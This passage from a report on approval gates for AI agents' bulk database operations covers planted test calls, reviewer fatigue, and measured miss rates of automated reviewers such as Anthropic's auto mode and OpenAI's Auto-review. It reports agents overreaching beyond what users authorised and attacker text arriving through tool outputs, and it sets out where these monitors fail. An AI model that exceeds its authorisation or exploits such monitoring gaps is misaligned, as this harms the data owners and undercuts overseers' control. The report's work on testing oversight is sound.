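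The other worry is that each checker relies on the other. The nursing papers raise this concern but don't report the size of the effect, though a company can calculate how much it could tolerate. Suppose the first reviewer catches 60% of errors and the second removes 29% of the rest, as in the hospital comparison. At the usual error rate and costs, a second review costs about $8 and pays for itself when a mistake costs more than about $6,900. But if the first reviewer relaxes and catches only 44%, the pair catches no more than one careful reviewer would alone.

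A second approver is worth trying for operations where a mistake would do the most damage, as long as the approval system hides the first reviewer's decision until the second has answered. The two reviewers should also know different things.

### The agent's user or a database specialist

The employee who made the request knows whether "remove" meant deleting accounts or taking them off a mailing list, while the specialist knows that deleting an account also deletes its invoices and that 4,800 trial customers are still active. Jobs also mattered in the hospital simulation, where physicians were more likely to notice documented allergies, and nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates and choosing the right syringe.

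Developers' accounts of supervising agents also suggest that users are good at noticing a wrong goal. Wu and colleagues found that developers stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. But in Yan's study, people who knew the task and had to approve each action still let through about 40% of the actions outside it. The researchers had assigned the task, so people might do better with their own requests. Hossain and colleagues gave participants the user's restriction in writing on the two fuller screens, and a company can do the same for a specialist.

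For bulk operations on production data, the specialist should normally make the final decision. The employee should first state the customer, the purpose and the expected number of rows. If the purpose is unclear, the specialist has to ask the employee rather than guess. A user can reasonably review alone when the operation affects only their own data and the screen describes the effect in terms they understand.

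### When nobody answers

If nobody answers a request, the system should refuse it. AWS recommends setting a time limit, then escalating to a second reviewer or a manager, and usually blocking the operation if there is still no answer. The team has to choose these backup reviewers in advance and check that they can judge the request. A manager who receives a deletion request at 11 p.m. with the note "urgent, please approve" is under pressure to approve it and may not know the data or the reason for deleting it.

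The gate should report an expired request to the agent as a refusal and block the agent from resubmitting the statement until a person asks again. If a deletion has a legal deadline, the remedy is to send the request earlier or arrange a standby reviewer, since automatic approval would remove the check when the reviewer is unavailable. The log should record timeouts separately from rejections, because a wrong statement that expires does no damage, but nobody caught the error and a reviewer might approve the same statement later.

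### What airports do

Airports face the same measurement problem, because real bombs are too rare to show how well security staff find them. Many use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener detects it and gives feedback. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before resuming screening.

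In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated the realism of 600 of these images from one European airport. Screeners at that airport detected 88% of projected threats in normal work, but the raters found 34% of the images unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. They found 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat was projected onto loose items in a tray, and 8% when it was projected into a piece of baggage.

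Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that screeners' scores on projected threats probably overstate how often they would detect real ones. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who score well also do better on a certification test. The study assessed realism, so it can't show whether projecting threats makes screeners catch more real ones, although that is one purpose of the practice.

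### Building planted calls

A planted call is a wrong operation that the team puts before reviewers to see whether they reject it. The most realistic ones start from a genuine past request with a correct statement and change one thing:

| Request | Change | Sign on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the inactive trial accounts | OR instead of AND | 19,800 accounts where the employee expected 1,200 |
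| Remove Alder's inactive trial accounts | A connection to Alden's database | The customer's name |
| Delete finished exports from before 2024 | No date limit | Last week's exports among the sample rows |

The planted mistakes should include both subtle and obvious ones, and the gate should produce their previews as usual, with real counts from a read-only transaction. Each mistake also has to be unambiguous. Turan found only moderate agreement about which actions were risky, even among simulated reviewers, so two specialists should agree beforehand that the request rules out the planted statement.

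A planted call must never be able to run. In Anthropic's test, the organisers changed only the displayed text of a harmless command, but that method is dangerous if the gate executes stored text, because a bug could store the false version. It is safer to keep planted calls in a separate table that the execution service has no permission to read. The approval screen can display them, but its Approve button only records an answer, and the execution service rejects any approval number that isn't in its own table. The team should first test this on staging with a harmless statement. The agent should never receive the planted call or its result, because it might try to run the statement itself.

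A careful reviewer may phone the employee named in the request, so that employee needs to know about the test and should answer truthfully that they didn't ask for these rows. The call counts as a catch if it leads the reviewer to reject the request.

Reviewers should know that planted calls exist, roughly how common they are, and that every other approval has real effects. They shouldn't know when a planted call is coming. As soon as the reviewer answers one, the screen should identify it and explain the mistake it contained. This gives reviewers feedback that the job otherwise lacks, and it stops someone who approved a planted deletion from raising a false alarm. The team should use the results to judge the gate rather than to discipline people, because two reviewers who both catch 60% of mistakes could easily score 9 and 15 out of 20 by chance.

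How often to plant wrong calls depends on the workload. At a gate with 5,000 requests a year, 50 planted calls raise the share of wrong operations only from 1% to about 2%. For the specialist with 100 requests a year, 20 planted calls would make more than one request in six wrong. Reviewers may then become more alert, which is useful, but the measured rate applies only while the planting continues. Testing the specialist on 20 statements in one afternoon is quicker but would probably overstate how many errors they catch in normal work, since the radiologists missed far fewer cancers in a test session than in the clinic.

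### What twenty planted calls can show

Suppose reviewers reject 12 of 20 planted calls. The measured catch rate is 60%, and the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If the true rate were 36%, reviewers would catch 12 or more only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 81%, they would catch 12 or fewer equally rarely. The interval narrows slowly as the number of planted calls grows:

| Caught | Measured rate | 95% interval |
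|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 45% to 74% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 70% |

If reviewers catch none of 20 faulty operations, their true catch rate could still be as high as about 14%. With a catch rate of *d*, the chance of missing all 20 is (1 − *d*)²⁰, which is about 5% when *d* is 14%.

These intervals account only for sampling error. If planted mistakes are easier to spot than real ones, the catch rate for real mistakes could be below the entire interval.

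The total can also hide a specific weakness. Reviewers who caught 12 of 20 planted mistakes might have caught 9 of the 10 OR mistakes but only 3 of the 10 wrong customers. If they were equally good at catching both, a gap that large would occur only about one time in fifty, so the team should improve how the screen identifies the customer. Testing the new screen would take more data. The team would need about 80 planted calls with each screen to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%.

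A reviewer could catch every planted call by rejecting everything, so the team also needs the false rejection rate.

### Keeping, redesigning or removing the gate

The team can put both ends of the interval into the cost condition. With one operation in a hundred wrong and the other costs as before, the expected cost of each operation is:

| Planted calls caught | Loss per mistake | Run without review | Hold | Refuse | Cheapest |
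|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | $1,000 | $10 | $10 to $14 | $297 | Run, or about equal |
| 12 of 20 | $10,000 | $100 | $27 to $72 | $297 | Hold |
| 12 of 20 | $40,000 | $400 | $84 to $264 | $297 | Hold |
| 0 of 20 | $1,000 | $10 | $17 to $18 | $297 | Run |
| 0 of 20 | $10,000 | $100 | $94 to $108 | $297 | Unclear |
| 0 of 20 | $40,000 | $400 | $352 to $408 | $297 | Refuse |

Twenty planted calls are often enough to make a decision, even though the interval is wide. If reviewers catch 12, holding the $40,000 deletions for approval is the best choice even if the true catch rate is only 36%. If they catch none, the company should have an engineer run those deletions instead of relying on reviewers, at least until a redesigned gate does better in a new test. It can remove the gate for the $1,000 operations.

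If the result is unclear, the team can redesign the review screen or plant more test calls. It should also calculate the result separately for each kind of mistake if some kinds do much more harm than others.

### Warning signs in the log

Planted calls take effort, while the approval log is already there. AWS recommends recording when each notification went out and when the reviewer answered, and checking periodically for patterns that suggest fatigue. Several patterns deserve a closer look, but most have an innocent explanation:

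| Sign | Possible problem | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals within two or three seconds | Nobody is reading the screen | The reviewer may have discussed the request beforehand |
| No rejections for months | Reviewers approve everything | There may have been nothing to reject |
| A rising approval rate with fewer comments | Attention is fading | The agent may have improved |
| Many approvals in one minute | Reviewers are clearing a backlog | They may have read similar requests together |
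| More timeouts | There are too many requests or too few reviewers | Reviewers may be leaving doubtful requests to expire |
| Fewer requests | Users have switched the gate off or found a way round it | The agent may have less work |

Long decision times aren't proof of careful reading either.

Whether a lack of rejections is a warning sign depends on the number of requests. If 1% of operations are wrong, a reviewer who sees 100 requests a year has a 37% chance of seeing no mistakes, so even a perfect reviewer could have nothing to reject. At 20 requests a day, reviewers would see about 2,500 requests in six months, with 25 expected mistakes. If they rejected none, either they are missing nearly every mistake or the agent is far more accurate than the team assumed.

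Yu and colleagues suggest a second inspection after one person approves many requests in a row, rotating reviewers, and showing reviewers their approval trend beside defects found later. The second inspection can find mistakes the first reviewer missed. Rotation makes sense when requests are frequent, but at two requests a week it would leave each specialist with even less practice. The trend is informative only if the team looks for defects, because a bad deletion that nobody notices would leave the reviewer's record looking perfect.

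A drop in requests is easier to investigate than fading attention. Some of the users in Zhong and colleagues' reports had approved everything in advance, which switches off the gate and leaves no decisions to examine. The team can compare the gate's log with the database's record of writes. If the database record shows a bulk deletion from the agent's account with no matching approval, the deletion didn't go through the gate.

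## Automated reviewers before or instead of a person

Human reviewers tire, get used to approving, and may see only one real mistake a year. An automated reviewer is a rule set or model that checks each proposed call and allows it, refuses it or escalates it to a person. A company can put one in front of its human reviewers, so that they see only the doubtful calls, or replace them with it. Coding agents have already moved towards replacing human reviewers. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start with an automated reviewer by default.

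### What an automated reviewer reads

Fixed rules can block a DELETE with no WHERE clause, but judging whether a statement goes beyond the employee's request takes a model. The model needs at least the request and the proposed call. It usually gets the agent's recent steps too, because a harmless-looking command may run a script the agent just wrote.

Developers disagree about what else to show the reviewer. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and all tool outputs before its classifier reads a session. The agent's messages could contain a persuasive but wrong justification, and an attacker's instructions usually enter through tool outputs. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overreaching actions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages along with the other two, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users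 had plainly requested.

Under this design, if a user never named job 123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that number in a query or made it up. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a similar feature, describes a reviewer that does receive tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts with read-only checks, but rarely does.

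A reviewer that receives no tool outputs would not have a row count the agent queried. The gate should count the rows itself anyway, and it can pass that figure to the reviewer. Anthropic already does this for code by giving its classifier the project's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Claude Code's auto mode allows reads and edits to files inside the project without review. A classifier checks shell commands, calls to outside tools and most other actions in two stages. In the first, a model answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons through the same information and makes the final decision.

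Anthropic tested a two-stage automated reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and adding the second reduced that to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

The system returns a blocked call to the agent with a reason, so a false rejection usually means one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

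The 17% is about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. The cases also came from actions that an employee had denied or that someone flagged later, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but assumed the user had agreed to more than they had. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. A classifier could easily make the same mistake with the invented company's OR statement, because the employee did ask for a deletion, but the statement deletes more than they asked for.

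In Anthropic's August 2026 test of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 937 (89%), while human testers refused 13.6%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), barely more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, well below their overall rate, so these commands seem to have been harder for people as well.

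Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the controlled test because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so those who approved manually may have been doing riskier work.

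### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. When it needs to go outside those limits, Auto-review sends the request to a second agent instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with this system.

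OpenAI's internal use of Codex illustrates how Auto-review reduces interruptions. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Without Auto-review, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped for the user after the other 3.

The reduction in stops measures convenience, since a reviewer that approved everything would reduce them even further. Auto-review's 99.1% approval rate has a similar weakness, because it comes from requests that users had approved, and some of those users may have approved them out of habit.

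On synthetic cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent overreached and 99.3% of actions prompted by an attacker's text. The second figure fell to 90.2% once the test included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Auto-review allowed the missed cases mostly because it rated the harm as too minor to justify a denial, and that researchers often agreed. A database owner might disagree, because the harm from a deletion depends on the data.

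Auto-review also checks only calls that would otherwise have needed a person's approval. If a team has configured its database tool to run without approval, a DELETE sent through that tool never reaches the reviewer. OpenAI describes Auto-review as a complement to good sandbox design and monitoring, not as a security guarantee.

### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 ambiguous requests to clean up code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services and delete stored files. A typical request was "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", when there were similar jobs the user had not authorised the agent to cancel. The researchers worked out the permitted targets from the wording of each request and classed an action as unsafe if it affected anything else. They counted each unsafe action that auto mode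 allowed as a miss. A model applied this rule to 253 actions, and a human who checked a sample of 50 agreed with it on 44.

Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (19.8%). It therefore blocked safe and unsafe actions at about the same rate. Ji and colleagues note that the agent retried some blocked commands, which inflates the number of false rejections. Still, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, so the benefit was small.

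The classifier did not receive 93 of the 253 actions because they were edits to files inside the project. Exempting such edits makes sense for code files, but some of these files held live records, such as the list of jobs. On the 160 actions it did evaluate, the classifier had a miss rate of 70.3% and a false rejection rate of 31.9%.

The classifier seemed to respond more to how broad an action was than to whether it was permitted. The miss rate was 94.4% when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide range, although differences between the four tasks explain part of the gap. If the same pattern holds for databases, a classifier would be more likely to stop a deletion of 19,800 accounts than a deletion of 1,190 accounts belonging to the wrong customer.

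### Why the miss rates differ so much

| Test | Wrong actions | Miss rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' sessions | 52 that someone had denied or flagged | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier evaluated | 91 on unauthorised targets | 70.3% | 31.9% |
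| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 on unauthorised targets | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The choice of cases probably explains most of the gap. A classifier can recognise a clearly dangerous command regardless of who asked for it, but Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, so the classifier had to work out exactly what the user had authorised. They describe their benchmark as a stress test and warn against comparing it directly with Anthropic's 17%.

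The two tests also define a miss differently. Ji and colleagues count cancelling one extra job the same as cancelling fifty, while Anthropic's set includes a case only if a person had objected to the action. Including file edits that the classifier never evaluated raises Ji and colleagues' miss rate from 70.3% to 81.0%. The product also changed between the tests. Ji and colleagues measured auto mode as of April 2026, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier before its August announcement.

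The OR statement is more like the ambiguous requests than the clearly dangerous commands, because the request is legitimate and the wrong rows are in the same table as the right ones. However, the form of the check seems to make a large difference in such cases. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested models on 40 scenarios, each with four versions of the same operation under different permissions. Direct review got all four versions right in 22 scenarios, and review based on a fixed schema did so in 34.

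### Choosing between execute, ask and refuse

A reviewer that can only allow or block actions cannot properly handle a reasonable request with an unclear target. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to choose between executing an action, asking a person and refusing. These choices resemble the three tiers for database operations, except that the model decides on each action separately and considers the user's task, the earlier steps and any stored notes about the user's preferences.

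The researchers used 9,203 labelled actions, about half of them from live business applications and the rest from public benchmarks. Two language models proposed the labels, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. These are the results on 1,436 test actions:

| Model | Correct decisions | Executed when it should have asked | Asked when it should have executed | Harmful actions refused |
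|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91% | 5% | 5% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73% | 15% | 14% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70% | 27% | 8% | 52% |

The comparison gives Safety Sentry an advantage because it was trained on examples labelled under the same scheme as the test, while the other models had only instructions. On an email service left out of the training, its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrank to four percentage points (85% against 81%).

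A team can adjust how often Safety Sentry asks. The model gives each answer a probability, and if refusal isn't the most likely answer, it calculates:

`q = p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask))`

The model executes the action if q, the probability of executing divided by the combined probability of executing or asking, reaches a threshold. Otherwise, it asks. For example, if it gives 55% to executing, 35% to asking and 10% to refusing, q is 0.61, so it would ask at a threshold of 0.68 and execute at 0.50. The threshold with the lowest combined rate of unnecessary and missing questions was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a structured-data service and 0.38 for a ticketing system. This combined rate counts unnecessary and missing questions as equally bad. When a mistake costs $40,000 and a question costs about $8, the threshold should be much higher.

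Safety Sentry's rules don't deal well with accidental bulk deletions. Under them, a single limited change should run, a bulk deletion meant to disrupt a service should be refused, and an action with an ambiguous target, an unchecked assumption or a serious irreversible effect should go to a person. The OR statement should probably go to a person too, but no rule mentions the number of rows. Another rule allows an action to run if an earlier search has already narrowed down the target. If the agent had first listed the accounts with the same mistaken OR, the model might treat that search as confirmation.

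Stored preferences can also mislead an automated reviewer. Chen and colleagues tested 100 actions for which the right answer depended on notes about the user. When the notes were outdated or contradictory, the model executed 12% of the actions it should have asked about, compared with 6% when they were clear. An employee's old note that routine cleanups need no approval shouldn't authorise a deletion today.

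### Finding out where a review helps

Comparing reviewed calls with unreviewed ones is usually a misleading way to judge whether reviews help, because teams review the calls that look risky, and those may fail more often even if the reviews help. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Knowing When to Intervene* by assigning reviews at random. Each tool call an agent proposed had a 50% chance of going to a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, which could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. They then compared how often the whole task succeeded with and without the review.

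In a simulated online shop, reviewing proposals to cancel orders or change their items improved the results of an agent running on GPT-5 nano. The result for payment changes was inconclusive. For a second agent, running on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing read calls had almost no effect on average, but reviewing calls that fetched account details helped.

The researchers also tested nine policies that each reviewed only one type of call, and all nine had higher estimated success than no review. In a second benchmark, the effect of reviewing time-related calls was uncertain overall (1.8 points, 95% interval −0.2 to 3.8) but clearer for one tool that builds timestamps (6.9 points, 1.2 to 12.6). With so many comparisons, some positive results could be due to chance.

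These results support reviewing selected types of call, but they don't identify which database operations need a person. The reviewer was a model, the agents were small, and the experiments measured task success rather than damage. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that stronger agents might benefit less. A company also couldn't test the need for review by randomly leaving irreversible deletions unreviewed, and if one operation in a hundred were wrong, the test would take years. It could instead randomly assign automated review to operations on a staging copy of the database.

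### What a model could infer about the 19,800 accounts

Given the request, the SQL and the counts from the gate, a capable model could notice the same warning signs in the OR statement as a human reviewer. The model could misread the OR as the agent did, but the measured count of 13,800 accounts on other plans is hard to reconcile with the request. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with shell commands. Its system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox, gives a model a short report of what changed, and keeps or undoes the result. Harm occurred in 7.8% of 102 tasks in which a tool did hidden damage, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. Caper also blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the same command was harmless. When a model merely predicted the effects, harm fell but false rejections did not.

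The comparison included Claude Code's auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so it doesn't measure Anthropic's product. The damage was also to files, not databases. Still, the study is good evidence for giving an automated reviewer measurements of an operation's effects, which a database gate can get by counting the affected rows or doing a trial run.

The corrected AND statement is a harder case. A model could establish that the statement's 1,200 accounts are all inactive and on trial, but not that the employee only wanted them taken off a mailing list. It also couldn't detect that a salesperson had promised forty of those customers an extension by phone, or that the finance team still needs some of their records for an audit. The company can write down some of this, for example in a list of accounts on hold that a simple rule could check, but only the data's owner can supply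 what nobody has written down.

### Replacing the person or keeping one

In Anthropic's August test, the classifier caught six times as many dangerous commands as people did, and its catch rate stayed the same regardless of session length. An automated reviewer also responds within seconds, so users have no reason to turn off permission checks to avoid waiting. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and even a mediocre reviewer would be an improvement for those users.

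The argument for having a person review irreversible operations is that automated reviewers' miss rates vary widely and that the owner has information no one else has. Anthropic has written that its auto mode is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

The cost condition shows how much depends on the miss rate. The table uses the invented company's figures, with one deletion in a hundred wrong and a loss of $40,000 per mistake. It assumes that an automated review costs almost nothing, that its false rejections cost $30 each, and that the automated reviewer and the person make independent errors. The automated reviewer has either the 17% miss rate and 0.4% false rejection rate from Anthropic's employee tests, or the 81% and 19.8% from the independent one:

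| Who reviews | Expected cost per deletion at a 17% miss rate | At an 81% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer only | $68 | $330 |
| Person only, catching 13.6% | $354 | $354 |
| Both, person catching 13.6% | $67 | $292 |
| Person only, catching 60% | $168 | $168 |
| Both, person catching 60% | $35 | $142 |

An inattentive person adds almost nothing to a good automated reviewer. If that person caught only 5% of what the automated reviewer missed, as in Anthropic's test, the company would do slightly better without them. A careful specialist is worth paying for in both columns. At an 81% miss rate, using the automated reviewer alone would cost more than refusing the deletion and having an engineer do the job, which costs $297.

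Filtering also means the specialist sees mistakes less often. If the automated reviewer misses 17% of wrong deletions, only about one in 580 of the deletions that reach the specialist would be wrong. At two requests a week, that is one mistake every five or six years, so the specialist would need planted calls to stay in practice at spotting them.

For now, it makes sense to have an automated reviewer check deletions that can't be undone before a specialist makes the final decision. If the company can reliably restore the data, the automated reviewer can replace the specialist.

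Evidence is missing on how often a specialist catches the mistakes that an automated reviewer lets through, but a company can measure this without risking any data. It can write a few hundred wrong statements based on past requests, run them through the automated reviewer without executing them, and plant some of the approved ones among the calls the specialist reviews. It should also include correct statements to measure false rejections. If the automated reviewer misses 17% of mistakes, the specialist has to catch about 12% of those to justify the cost of the review. If the specialist rejects 10 of 20 planted mistakes, their true catch rate is probably between 27% and 73%, and the company should keep them. If they reject none, it is probably below 14%, and the review is unlikely to be worth much more than it costs.
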